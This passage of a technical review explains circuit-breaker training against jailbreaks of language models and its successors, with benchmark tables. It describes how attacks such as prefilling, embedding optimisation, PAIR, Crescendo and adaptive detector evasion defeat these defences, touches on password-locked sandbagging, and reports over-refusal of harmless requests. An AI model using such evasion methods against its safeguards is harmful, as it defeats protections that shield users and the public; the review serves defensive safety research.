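When a training example includes a request, the training moves the representations of both the request and the answer. Some of the protection may therefore come from recognising harmful requests, which disguised prompts are designed to prevent. The published experiments don't separate this from the effect of rerouting the answers.

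### The losses in two dimensions

Let r be the original model's representation of a token and r′ the retrained model's representation of the same token. For text in the circuit breaker set, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s=\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{r\cdot r'}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert r'\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the original model represented a token of burglary advice as (3, 4). The table shows the loss for several possible values of r′.

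| Retrained representation | Cosine with (3, 4) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (40, −30) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

Training starts from a copy of the original model, so the loss starts at 1. It falls as the vector turns away from the original and reaches zero at a right angle, beyond which turning further doesn't lower it. The vector's length doesn't affect the loss, so (4, −3) and (40, −30) give the same value.

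For text in the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_r=\lVert r-r'\rVert_2$$

If the representation of a token in the answer about pruning roses moves from (3, 4) to (6, 8), its direction stays the same but the loss is 5. Harmless representations therefore have to keep both their direction and their length.

The total loss is a weighted sum, and the weights change during training. At step t of T,

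$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_s+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

For Llama 3, T was 150 and α was 10. The weights are about 9.97 for rerouting and 0.03 for retaining at the first step, 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and 5 each at the end. Suppose that halfway through, the burglary token has turned to a cosine of 0.6 and the rose token has drifted by a distance of 0.4. The total is then 7.5 × 0.6 + 2.5 × 0.4, or 5.5. The drift contributes 1.0 of this, but the same drift would contribute about 0.01 at the first step and 2.0 at the last. Training therefore starts with almost all the weight on moving the harmful representations, and gradually puts more on keeping those of harmless text in place.

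Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Training ran for 150 steps with 16 examples per batch, so it used at most 2,400 examples from each set. It took 20 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, less time than it takes to produce a single GCG string.

### Why a random target worked less well

The rerouting loss specifies where a harmful representation must not point, but sets no target for it. RMU, an earlier method that makes a model forget hazardous knowledge, does set one by pulling the representations of hazardous text towards a single random vector of large magnitude.

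In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given vector, so RMU should also turn harmful representations away from their original directions. But RMU is much more restrictive, because it requires every harmful token to end up at the same point. Any perpendicular direction satisfies the cosine loss, so training can find one that disturbs harmless text less. This plausibly explains why the cosine loss works better, though the experiments don't test it directly.

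On Llama 3, training with RMU's loss failed to converge. A variant that drew a new random vector with only positive entries at each step did converge, but 9.7 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 2.5 per cent for the cosine loss. On Mistral 7B, the other main model, RMU let through fewer attacks than the cosine loss (2.8 per cent against 7.0 per cent), but the model scored lower with RMU on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of ten (7.1 against 7.5). The cosine loss therefore balances safety and usefulness better, although it doesn't always stop more attacks.

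RMU may have failed on Llama 3 because of its settings, since the target's length needs careful tuning. Zhang and colleagues later trained Llama 3.1 with RMU successfully. On harmful requests that had not appeared in training, GCG succeeded 8 per cent of the time with RMU and 3 per cent with circuit breakers, while PAIR succeeded 9 per cent of the time with RMU and 7 per cent with circuit breakers.

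### What happens when the mechanism fires

The rerouting loss doesn't train the model to say anything in particular once its representations have been rerouted, and the model often produces nonsense. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues, 2025) shows the retrained Llama 3's replies to five plain harmful requests. Four are ordinary refusals of a sentence or two, since the model keeps its earlier safety training. The fifth starts with a few broken phrases and then keeps repeating a meaningless fragment.

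Zou and colleagues gave the opening words of a harmful answer to a model with and without circuit breakers, and compared the two sets of representations. These hardly differed at layer 5, but from layer 10 onwards the cosine similarity between them changed sharply while the model was still processing the supplied words. When the researchers disguised a key word, the change on Mistral came only after the model had started writing, which they describe as common under attack.

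The representations also often became much longer, though they weren't trained to. The rerouting loss ignores length, so it didn't prevent this.

These comparisons cover only a few prompts, but they are good evidence that training changed the representations as intended. The change begins at layer 10 because that is the first layer at which the researchers applied the loss, so the comparisons don't show that harmfulness is located there.

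Zhang and colleagues measured how circuit breakers change the probability that Llama 3.1 assigns to harmful answers. They took answers to requests that were not in its training set and calculated their perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the text. Before circuit-breaker training, the perplexity was 1.71, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 58 per cent for each token. Afterwards it was 1.76 million, which corresponds to less than one in a million.

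Gibberish is as useless as a refusal to someone seeking help with a burglary, but it is worse for someone whose harmless question triggers the circuit breaker by mistake, because it gives no hint of what went wrong. *AnchorRep* (2026) points out that attack success rates don't measure this problem, and proposes measuring how often a defended model garbles its answers to safe prompts. Zou and colleagues suggest two remedies but did not test them. Training could route harmful representations towards those of a refusal or of the token that ends an answer. Alternatively, a detector could stop the answer and display a message when the circuit breaker fires.

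### Results on HarmBench in 2024

The main tests used HarmBench requests, with HarmBench's classifier as the judge and manual checks of its verdicts. They included seven attacks that need only text or query access, or optimise a string of ordinary tokens, and three that need more control:

- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer. Anyone running an open model can do this, and some companies allowed it through their interfaces.
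- The embedding attack optimises the vectors that enter the first layer, without requiring them to match any real tokens.
- The representation attack adds vectors inside the model to weaken its tendency to refuse.

The table gives success rates in per cent. The seven include plain requests with no attack. R2D2 is a version of Mistral 7B trained on GCG attacks.

| Attack | Mistral | R2D2 | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
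|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Handwritten | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
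| Representation | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

These results were remarkable for the time, especially as the training had included no jailbreak prompts. R2D2 resisted the attack it had trained on slightly better than the circuit-breaker models did, but TAP and PAIR still succeeded against it most of the time. Rerouting acts on the whole answer, and the success rate of prefilling on Llama 3 fell from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent. That drop is also striking because prefilling exploits the weakness that Qi and colleagues had found in ordinary safety training.

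Llama 3's average depends heavily on the three attacks that need extra control, which succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on the original model. Over the other seven rows, the average fell from 17.8 to 2.4 per cent. That drop is still large, and it better reflects the risk from users who can only send prompts.

PAIR kept about a third of its success rate on Mistral and two fifths on Llama 3. Zhang and colleagues also found PAIR the most successful attack on models with circuit breakers, and they examined the cases in which it beat this and similar defences. Many were open-ended requests, such as one for a persuasive article that denies historical facts. A limited set of training examples covers misleading articles poorly because they can be written in countless ways, whereas instructions for building a device closely resemble one another.

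The low success rates for the optimised attacks may also be misleading. GCG and the embedding attack search for an input that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. A model with circuit breakers can begin that way and still break down a few words later, so the search may reach its goal without producing a jailbreak. An attack aimed at the rest of the answer would be a harder test. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later reached a 100 per cent success rate with a few changes to the embedding attack.

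The translation test used six languages, including Mandarin and Guarani. On Llama 3, circuit breakers cut the success rate of harmful requests from 24.8 to 3.3 per cent in Mandarin and from 22.4 to 2.9 per cent in Thai. If the training answers were in English, this supports the idea that the same harmful content has similar representations however a user asks for it. The defence transferred less completely on Mistral, where 12.8 per cent of the Thai requests still succeeded.

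### The cost to ordinary users

Circuit breakers barely changed the models' scores on standard tests of ability. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama 3. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 on Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 on Llama 3. The largest drop on any one of these six tests was about two points, on a task of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text.

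Circuit breakers made models refuse more harmless requests. The researchers tested this on 500 non-toxic English requests that real users had sent to GPT-4, taken from the WildChat collection. They counted refusal phrases and, for models with circuit breakers, also used perplexity to catch garbled answers. With circuit breakers, the refusal rate rose from 2.0 to 3.4 per cent on Mistral and from 2.2 to 6.2 per cent on Llama 3. R2D2 refused 10.6 per cent of the requests and Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6 per cent.

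On Llama 3, the defence raised the number of harmless requests that were refused or garbled from 11 to 31 out of 500, or one more in every 25. Zou and colleagues correctly stress that their models refused far less than Claude 3 Opus, but the comparison with the original model matters more to a developer deciding whether to add the defence. An ability test such as MT-Bench would hardly detect the increase, because few of its questions are close to a sensitive topic.

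The same paper introduces Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling representations. Cygnet gave no harmful answers in nine of the ten tests. The tenth, the embedding attack, succeeded 7.9 per cent of the time, which makes the average across all ten 0.8 per cent. Cygnet scored higher than the original Llama 3 on MT-Bench (8.21) and on the knowledge and reasoning tests (71.9). But the paper doesn't identify the other methods, so readers can't tell how much circuit breakers contributed. It also gives no over-refusal rate for Cygnet, and a model that gives so few harmful answers may well be refusing many harmless requests.

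### Harms outside the training data

The circuit breaker set and HarmBench cover many of the same subjects, so the main results don't show how well the defence works against kinds of harm it wasn't trained on. To test this, the researchers split the training data into six categories, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six.

On Llama 3, each model best resisted attacks in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities also gave fairly good protection in other categories, while training on cybercrime gave less. How well the defence worked in a new category depended mainly on how similar that category was to the training data. The category made less difference on Mistral. A developer worried about a particular danger should therefore include examples of it in the training data rather than rely on general harmful text.

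Zhang and colleagues found better generalisation with much less data. They trained Llama 3.1 with circuit breakers on 100 HarmBench requests, then tested it on those and 100 new ones. GCG succeeded on 1 per cent of the training requests and 3 per cent of the new ones, and PAIR on 7 per cent of both. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded on 14 per cent of the training requests and 19 per cent of the new ones. The two results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues held back individual requests from one benchmark, not whole categories.

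### Images and agents

An attacker can also jailbreak a model that reads images by making small changes to a picture. Researchers who work on image classifiers have not found a defence against such changes that keeps accuracy high. Zou and colleagues applied circuit breakers to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, which answers questions about pictures, and left the image-processing part unchanged. They tested the model on 133 harmful pairs, each made up of a picture and a request. The attacker could change each colour value in the picture by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, and again tried to make the model begin its answer by agreeing to the request.

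They also trained Llama 3 for use in agents, systems that act by calling functions, for instance to send an email or open a web page. The test had 100 requests for harmful actions such as fraud. In the harder version, the attacker forced the reply to begin with the name of the function, an option that major providers offered at the time. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with. It also includes a simpler defence, a prompt telling the model to avoid harmful responses.

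| Test | Original model | With safety prompt | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, unaltered | 77.4 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Image, altered | 91.0 | 96.2 | 14.3 |
| Agent, direct request | 58 | 29 | 8 |
| Agent, forced function call | 82 | 78 | 14 |

The safety prompt helped only when the model was not under attack. Circuit breakers protected the model much better under attack, and scores on the ordinary image and function-calling tests changed by little more than a point. Compliance with harmful requests averaged 14.3 per cent when the images were altered, but it varied by category. The model complied with 22.9 per cent of requests about illegal activity and none of those about malware or hate speech. The agent results suggest that the method can block harmful actions as well as harmful text, although the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, assessed only whether the model made the function call.

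### Probes that read the same representations

If harmful answers have recognisable representations, a developer could watch for them without changing the model. Zou and colleagues tested this with two probes, small classifiers that take a token's representation as input. One was linear, so it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. The other was a neural network with two small hidden layers. They trained both on the data they had used for rerouting. The probe scores each token as the model writes its answer, and if it flags any token, the system stops and replaces the answer with a refusal.

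A probe that flags everything would stop every attack, so the researchers set the probe's threshold so that its over-refusal rate on WildChat was about the same as that of circuit breakers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and defence | WildChat refusals | No attack | Handwritten | TAP | GCG | Embedding | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.0 | 57.8 | 77.4 | 85.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 80.4 |
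| Linear probe | 3.6 | 16.6 | 7.4 | 27.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 17.2 |
| Network probe | 3.6 | 12.5 | 5.2 | 26.2 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.4 | 44.5 | 80.4 | 32.6 |
| Linear probe | 6.2 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Network probe | 6.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

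(The paper prints averages of 80.6 for undefended Mistral and 19.0 for its linear probe, which don't match the five rates it lists, so the table gives the recalculated values.)

Circuit breakers did best on average, but on Mistral the network probe came within about three points of them and beat them on the handwritten and embedding attacks. This is a strong result for reading representations, given that the probes are simple and return a polite refusal instead of gibberish.

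The probes faced a weaker test, however, because the attacker didn't know about them and so didn't try to evade them. An attack optimised on a model with circuit breakers is also optimised against the defence, because the defence is part of the weights. An attacker who can read a probe's weights could search for a prompt that gets a harmful answer and keeps the probe's score low. Someone who downloads an open model can also run it without the probe, whereas removing circuit breakers takes at least some further training.

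A probe can work even when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal, possibly because the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that they lie along distinct directions. But a probe trained on two collections of text may also detect differences between them other than harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained network probes on the circuit breaker and retain sets, and these classified tokens with 99.7 per cent accuracy on the original Llama 3 and 99.9 per cent on the retrained one. The harmful text came from one model and the harmless text from other sources, so differences in style could explain some of this accuracy. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that, on an unfamiliar set of prompts, probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 per cent of the harmless requests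 that sounded harmful.

Companies have since deployed probes because they take almost no compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and nobody found a universal jailbreak for it in more than 1,700 hours of attempts. Its flag rate isn't comparable with the 6.2 per cent on WildChat, because it screens only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

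Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google uses to detect prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. A basic linear probe missed 99 per cent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while the design they selected missed 3 per cent. That design missed 2.4 per cent of prompts made with known jailbreak methods, but 42.5 per cent of prompts that a model had newly written as stories. They say their techniques do little against adaptive attacks, which Zou and colleagues had left for later testing.

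### The intended scope

Zou and colleagues claim the defence works only for content that a model should never produce. It doesn't protect against an attacker who wants to make a model mislabel a picture of a cat, because no label is harmful in itself. It also doesn't cover the many requests whose harm depends on the circumstances. Zhang and colleagues give the example of building a chemical sprayer, which could be for a garden or for a harmful purpose. When they tested a related method that also makes harmful answers improbable, requests of this kind were among those it handled poorly.

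The other limit is that the defence was trained and tested on single-turn conversations. It gives some protection in longer ones, but how much varies widely. *D-Judge* (2026) reports that circuit breakers cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama 3 from 45.6 to 17.0 per cent, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the success rate of another, Crescendo, fell only from 64.2 to 54.2 per cent. In five successful Crescendo conversations, they also found that the model's representations of the same harmful answer usually looked more harmless when it processed the answer with the whole conversation than with only the last message. The original argument for circuit breakers assumed that these representations would not depend on how the attacker obtained the answer.

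## Later tests and successors of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues published circuit breakers in June 2024. In July, Schwinn and Geisler repeated one of the original tests, the embedding attack, which requires access to the model's weights. The success rates first reported for this attack were suspiciously low, since in other areas of machine learning an attacker who can change the input vectors without limit normally succeeds every time.

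Schwinn and Geisler first improved the search and then changed the scoring, but kept HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Mistral with circuit breakers | Llama 3 with circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original search, one answer per request | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Improved search, one answer per request | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Improved search, any of 20 answers | 100 | 100 |

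The rates of 57.2 and 51.7 per cent are the fairest comparison with the original results, because only the search had changed. They show that the original search was too weak to measure the defence. The rates of 100 per cent are partly due to more generous counting. If each answer had an independent 14 per cent chance of being harmful, a set of 20 would contain at least one harmful answer about 95 per cent of the time.

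Counting a request as broken if any of 20 answers is harmful is still reasonable when the attacker has the model's weights, because such an attacker can keep generating answers until one is useful. But it also raises the risk of a false alarm, since the judge could wrongly flag any of the 20 answers as harmful. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 random answers and found one false alarm, on a request that had also produced answers that really were harmful. They read 20 more that the judge had passed as harmless and found that three were harmful.

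The new attack also succeeded 100 per cent of the time against three models without circuit breakers (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and an earlier Mistral). The defence may have slowed the attack but did not stop it. Schwinn and Geisler call the access the attack needs unrealistic for a closed model, so the result matters mainly for open-weight ones. They add that other testers were finding weaknesses to handwritten jailbreaks, but give no rates.

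### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Nasr and colleagues showed in October 2025 that circuit breakers were vulnerable to prompts in ordinary text, which anyone can type into a chatbot, as well as to attacks on embeddings. Their attack succeeded on 100 per cent of HarmBench requests. They checked the successes by hand to make sure that the attack had not fooled the judge.

Most of the twelve defences they tested address prompt injection, in which a third party plants text in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The table gives the highest success rate (in per cent) they report for an automated attack on each defence.

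| Defence | Method | Problem tested | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Injection | Over 95 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Injection | Over 95 |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | Jailbreaks | 98 |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | Jailbreaks | 100 |
| StruQ | Retrains the model | Injection | 100 |
| MetaSecAlign | Retrains the model | Injection | 96 |
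| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Injection | Over 90 |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | Injection | 71 |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test task | Injection | Over 80 |
| MELON | Second run with a dummy task | Injection | 95 |

(For Data Sentinel, the figure is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do.)

The twelve defences include neither RA-LLM nor any smoothing defence, so the study does not measure how SmoothLLM or its successors would fare against the same attackers. The study also included a competition in which more than 500 human participants broke every defence they faced, but the results reported for them concern prompt injection, not circuit breakers.

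### Should the attacker's effort count?

Nasr and colleagues give the attacker plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A defence can look secure only because the tester gave up early, as the embedding results on circuit breakers show. The researchers make an exception for defences that, like good encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not for those that a cluster of graphics processors can break within 24 hours.

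Few people who want help with a burglary have a computing cluster, so a defence that stops everyone else is still worth having. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attacks. Defences that slow attackers down also help. The UK AI Security Institute needed seven hours instead of ten minutes to jailbreak a model, which would have given a company watching its traffic far longer to notice the attempts and close the account.

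The value of making jailbreaks more expensive depends on whether attackers can reuse them. If every request needs a new search, each user pays the full cost, but if one prompt works on many requests and is shared, a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find costs a thousand users only $14 each. With open-weight models, attackers can also search in private for as long as necessary, and no provider can close their accounts. The added cost is therefore a much stronger argument for using circuit breakers on hosted models than on downloadable ones.

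### What the failures say about rerouting

Zou and colleagues had argued that a developer who reroutes the states behind harmful answers does not need to anticipate the attack. This is true of the training, which used no jailbreak prompts and still reduced the success of many attacks. But the training can only reroute states that appear in its examples, so an attacker who searches for long enough may find a prompt that leads to the same harmful answer through other states.

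Nasr and colleagues explain the failure differently, grouping circuit breakers with defences trained on existing attacks and concluding that training against a fixed set of attacks does not generalise. But the training data for circuit breakers contained no attacks. A more likely cause is that the harmful answers in the data covered too few of the internal states in which a model can give harmful help. This is consistent with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that a model could represent a harmful answer as harmless when it followed a long conversation. An attack success rate of 100 per cent can't establish which explanation is right, because it does not show what happened inside the model.

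The ability to give the harmful answer also remains in the model. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, trained a model to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and then added rerouting. With the password, the model scored within four percentage points of its original level, and removing the rerouting adapter restored its earlier behaviour, so the rerouting had blocked the ability without erasing it. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions rather than jailbreaks, but harmful knowledge probably survives in the same way, in which case an attacker needs only a way around the block.

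### Adding conversations and borderline questions

If gaps in the training data explain some of the failures, filling them should help. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, retrained circuit breakers on harmful multi-turn conversations and found that the retrained models resisted three automated multi-turn attacks much better. However, they also refused many more harmless questions, especially those that mention something dangerous for a good reason, such as a question about what a drug does to the body.

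Lu and colleagues plotted the models' representations and found that those of such borderline questions, with their answers, overlapped with those of harmful requests. Rerouting the harmful ones therefore disturbed the harmless ones too. Their method, X-Boundary, keeps the rerouting and retain losses and adds a third to separate the two groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r'_{\text{refusal}},\,r_{\text{borderline}})\big)$$

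Here r′ is the representation in the model being trained and r is the one in the original model. The loss is zero once the representation of a refusal is at right angles to that of a borderline harmless answer. The loss uses refusals because the training moves most of the harmful representations towards them. The table shows the results for Llama 3 as percentages, with "Circuit breakers" meaning the version retrained on conversations.

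| Test | Original | Circuit breakers | X-Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack success | 58.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| RedQueen success | 25.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Crescendo success | 34.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Harmless refused: XSTest | 6.8 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| Harmless refused: OKTest | 9.0 | 27.7 | 14.0 |
| Harmless refused: OR-Bench | 8.0 | 36.0 | 8.0 |
| Harmless refused: PHTest | 13.7 | 52.0 | 28.7 |

The separation barely reduces protection and removes most of the extra refusals, though on PHTest the model still refuses twice as many harmless questions as before. Results were similar on Qwen2.5 and Mistral. On Mistral, the retrained circuit breakers refused 55 per cent of OR-Bench's harmless questions, compared with about 10 per cent for X-Boundary. X-Boundary's retain set also includes borderline questions, so if the retrained circuit breakers had fewer of these, part of the difference may come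 from the data.

Crescendo's success rate fell from 34 to 10 per cent in this test, but by only ten percentage points in Bullwinkel and colleagues' test of the original circuit breakers. The two tests differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the weakness in conversations came from a lack of conversational training examples. It also means that the developer had to anticipate this type of attack after all. The ActorAttack results may overstate how well both defences work, because the training conversations came from the research that introduced that attack. None of the three attacks was designed to defeat X-Boundary.

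### Pushing harmful representations further away

RepBend, which Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced in April 2025, changes the loss more radically. Let v_s be the difference between the new and the original representation of a safe text, and v_u the same difference for a harmful one. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\lVert v_s\rVert-\alpha\lVert v_u\rVert-\beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u)+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

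The first term keeps safe representations in place, and the second rewards moving harmful ones as far as possible. The third makes the representations of harmful requests (the set A_u) resemble one another, so that the model consistently refuses them instead of producing gibberish. The last keeps the new model's word probabilities on safe text close to the original model's.

The rerouting loss does not depend on length, so in the earlier two-number example it is the same whether (3, 4) moves to (4, −3) or to (40, −30). RepBend's second term rewards the move to (40, −30) more, because that point is about 50 units from the original, compared with about seven for (4, −3). But it also gives some reward for moving to (6, 8), which lengthens the vector without changing its direction.

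Yousefpour and colleagues ran eight attacks and benchmarks on RepBend, on the circuit-breaker models that Zou and colleagues released, and on circuit breakers they trained themselves. The harmless prompts in the table are WildJailbreak prompts that look harmful. All figures are percentages.

| Model and defence | Average attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 60.6 | 100 |
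| Released circuit breakers | 11.7 | 82.0 |
| Retrained circuit breakers | 19.2 | 97.6 |
| RepBend | 3.2 | 93.6 |
| Llama 3 | 34.0 | 92.0 |
| Released circuit breakers | 8.0 | 52.4 |
| Retrained circuit breakers | 8.6 | 89.2 |
| RepBend | 3.1 | 89.2 |

The released Llama 3 model answered barely half of the harmless prompts, although Zou and colleagues had measured a refusal rate of only 6.2 per cent on ordinary requests. Harmless prompts that look harmful are a much harder test. The comparison slightly favours RepBend, because Yousefpour and colleagues drew some of its training data from WildJailbreak. On XSTest, the released model and RepBend both answered about 85 per cent of the harmless questions, but that comparison favours the released model, because the original circuit-breaker training included XSTest.

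Another reason for caution about RepBend's low rates is that the embedding attack used to test it was probably too weak. The attack succeeded against RepBend only 2.5 per cent of the time on Mistral and 3.3 per cent on Llama 3. In the same study, it succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time against the released Mistral circuit breakers, whereas Schwinn and Geisler's better search reached 57.2 per cent with one answer per request.

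Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that further training on harmful data restores the harmful behaviour, that the model can still produce gibberish, and that results are sometimes sensitive to the loss weights. The gains were smaller with less tuning. On Gemma 2 2B, the success rate of plain HarmBench requests fell from 11.6 to 6.6 per cent, while the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered fell from 98.8 to 82.8 per cent.

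### Training on the model's current failures

The methods so far use training examples chosen before training begins. Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *JPU*, instead keep looking for prompts that still work on the model as it changes. (JPU stands for Jailbreak Path Unlearning.) They describe the goal as a contest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\big[\mathcal{L}_p(x)\big]+\lambda\mathcal{L}_u$$

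The attacker chooses a strategy π for producing prompts x that make the loss on jailbreaks, L_p, as large as possible. The developer adjusts the weights θ to make it as small as possible, while a second loss, L_u, preserves ordinary abilities. In practice, each round has three steps:

1. Test a pool of jailbreak prompts on the current model, keep those that it fails to refuse, and add variations of them.
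2. Trace which connections inside the model contribute most to a compliant answer, and leave out those that matter for ordinary text.
3. Adjust the selected connections so that the model refuses and its representations move towards those of safe answers.

Nasr and colleagues point out that, in image recognition, training has produced real robustness only when the developer optimised the attacks during training. JPU partly does this, but it searches among variations of known jailbreaks, which is much weaker than the maximisation in the formula.

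The main test, MIX-JAIL, has 70,000 prompts made with six jailbreak methods. The table gives percentages, and the last column shows how often the model refused harmless XSTest questions.

| Model and defence | MIX-JAIL success | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 21.2 | 28.8 |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2 | 29.8 |
| JPU | 4.4 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| Circuit breakers | 14.8 | 5.6 |
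| JPU | 12.2 | 1.6 |

JPU clearly helped on Llama 2, and it lowered over-refusal on both models, which is unusual for a defence. On Llama 3, it removed only about a quarter of the successful attacks. JPU had an advantage in this test because Wang and colleagues trained it on harmful requests from the same set of 50 that MIX-JAIL uses. The results are therefore better evidence of how it handles new prompts for familiar requests than of how it handles new requests.

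Wang and colleagues also found that more attacks succeeded with a fixed pool than with this moving one, even when the fixed pool contained the full range of jailbreak types. This supports their idea that the examples should follow the model's current weaknesses. The moving pool covers only attacks made by rewriting prompts. They suggest adding optimised attacks such as GCG, which would bring the method closer to the contest in the formula.

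### A detector that one score could defeat

Some successors leave the model unchanged and inspect its representations. JBShield gives each prompt two scores, one for how harmful its content looks and one for how much it resembles a known type of jailbreak, and raises an alarm only if both are high. Its developers reported an attack success rate of zero against adapted versions of GCG on Llama 3. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar's *Revisiting JBShield* repeated the test with an attacker who had full access to the model and the detector.

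JBShield flags a prompt only when two scores are high, so an attacker needs to lower only one. The new attack kept the harmfulness score below its threshold in nearly every case, while the jailbreak score stayed high. The best version produced strings for 88 of 100 requests, and 53.4 per cent of those strings got a harmful answer without being flagged. That is 47 successes in 100 requests, so the 53.4 per cent rate somewhat overstates the attack's success. The rate fell to 30.7 per cent when JBShield also adjusted the model's representations to encourage a refusal. Recalibrating the detector with different numbers of examples did not stop the attack, and one recalibrated version let through 64.1 per cent.

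Derya and Sunar propose a replacement called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the representations align with the direction associated with refusal, at three layers and for each of the last five tokens. This gives 15 numbers, which form a vector f. RTV then calculates how far f lies from the average μ for harmless prompts, and from the average for plain harmful ones:

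$$d=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

The matrix Σ describes how the 15 numbers normally vary together, so an unusual combination counts as distant even if each number looks normal. If f is far from both groups, RTV flags the prompt. It lets through plain harmful requests, which the model should refuse by itself. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks. With its threshold set to flag about 5 per cent of normal prompts, it caught all 164 attacks that either had evaded JBShield's harmfulness score or came from the other versions of the new attack.

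When Derya and Sunar adapted the attack to RTV, it succeeded on 7 per cent of requests and took 13 times as many search steps. RTV seems to make attacks considerably harder, but the printed formula for the adapted attack appears to contain a mistake. One term rewards moving away from the harmless group, although the text describes the opposite. If the experiments used the formula as printed, this term hindered the attack, and 7 per cent may be far below what a corrected version would achieve. In a pilot, the attack did best with the smallest weight tested for that term, which fits this explanation. Most searches also used nearly all of their 600 steps, so allowing more steps might have raised the success rate.

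RTV was worse than JBShield at detecting several ordinary attacks. It caught 58 per cent of PAIR prompts to JBShield's 77 per cent, and 72 per cent of AutoDAN prompts to JBShield's 97 per cent, though JBShield had been given examples of each type. Fluent prompts tend to produce representations close to those of harmless text. All the tests used Llama-3-8B, so RTV's performance on other models is unknown.

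### What developers have deployed

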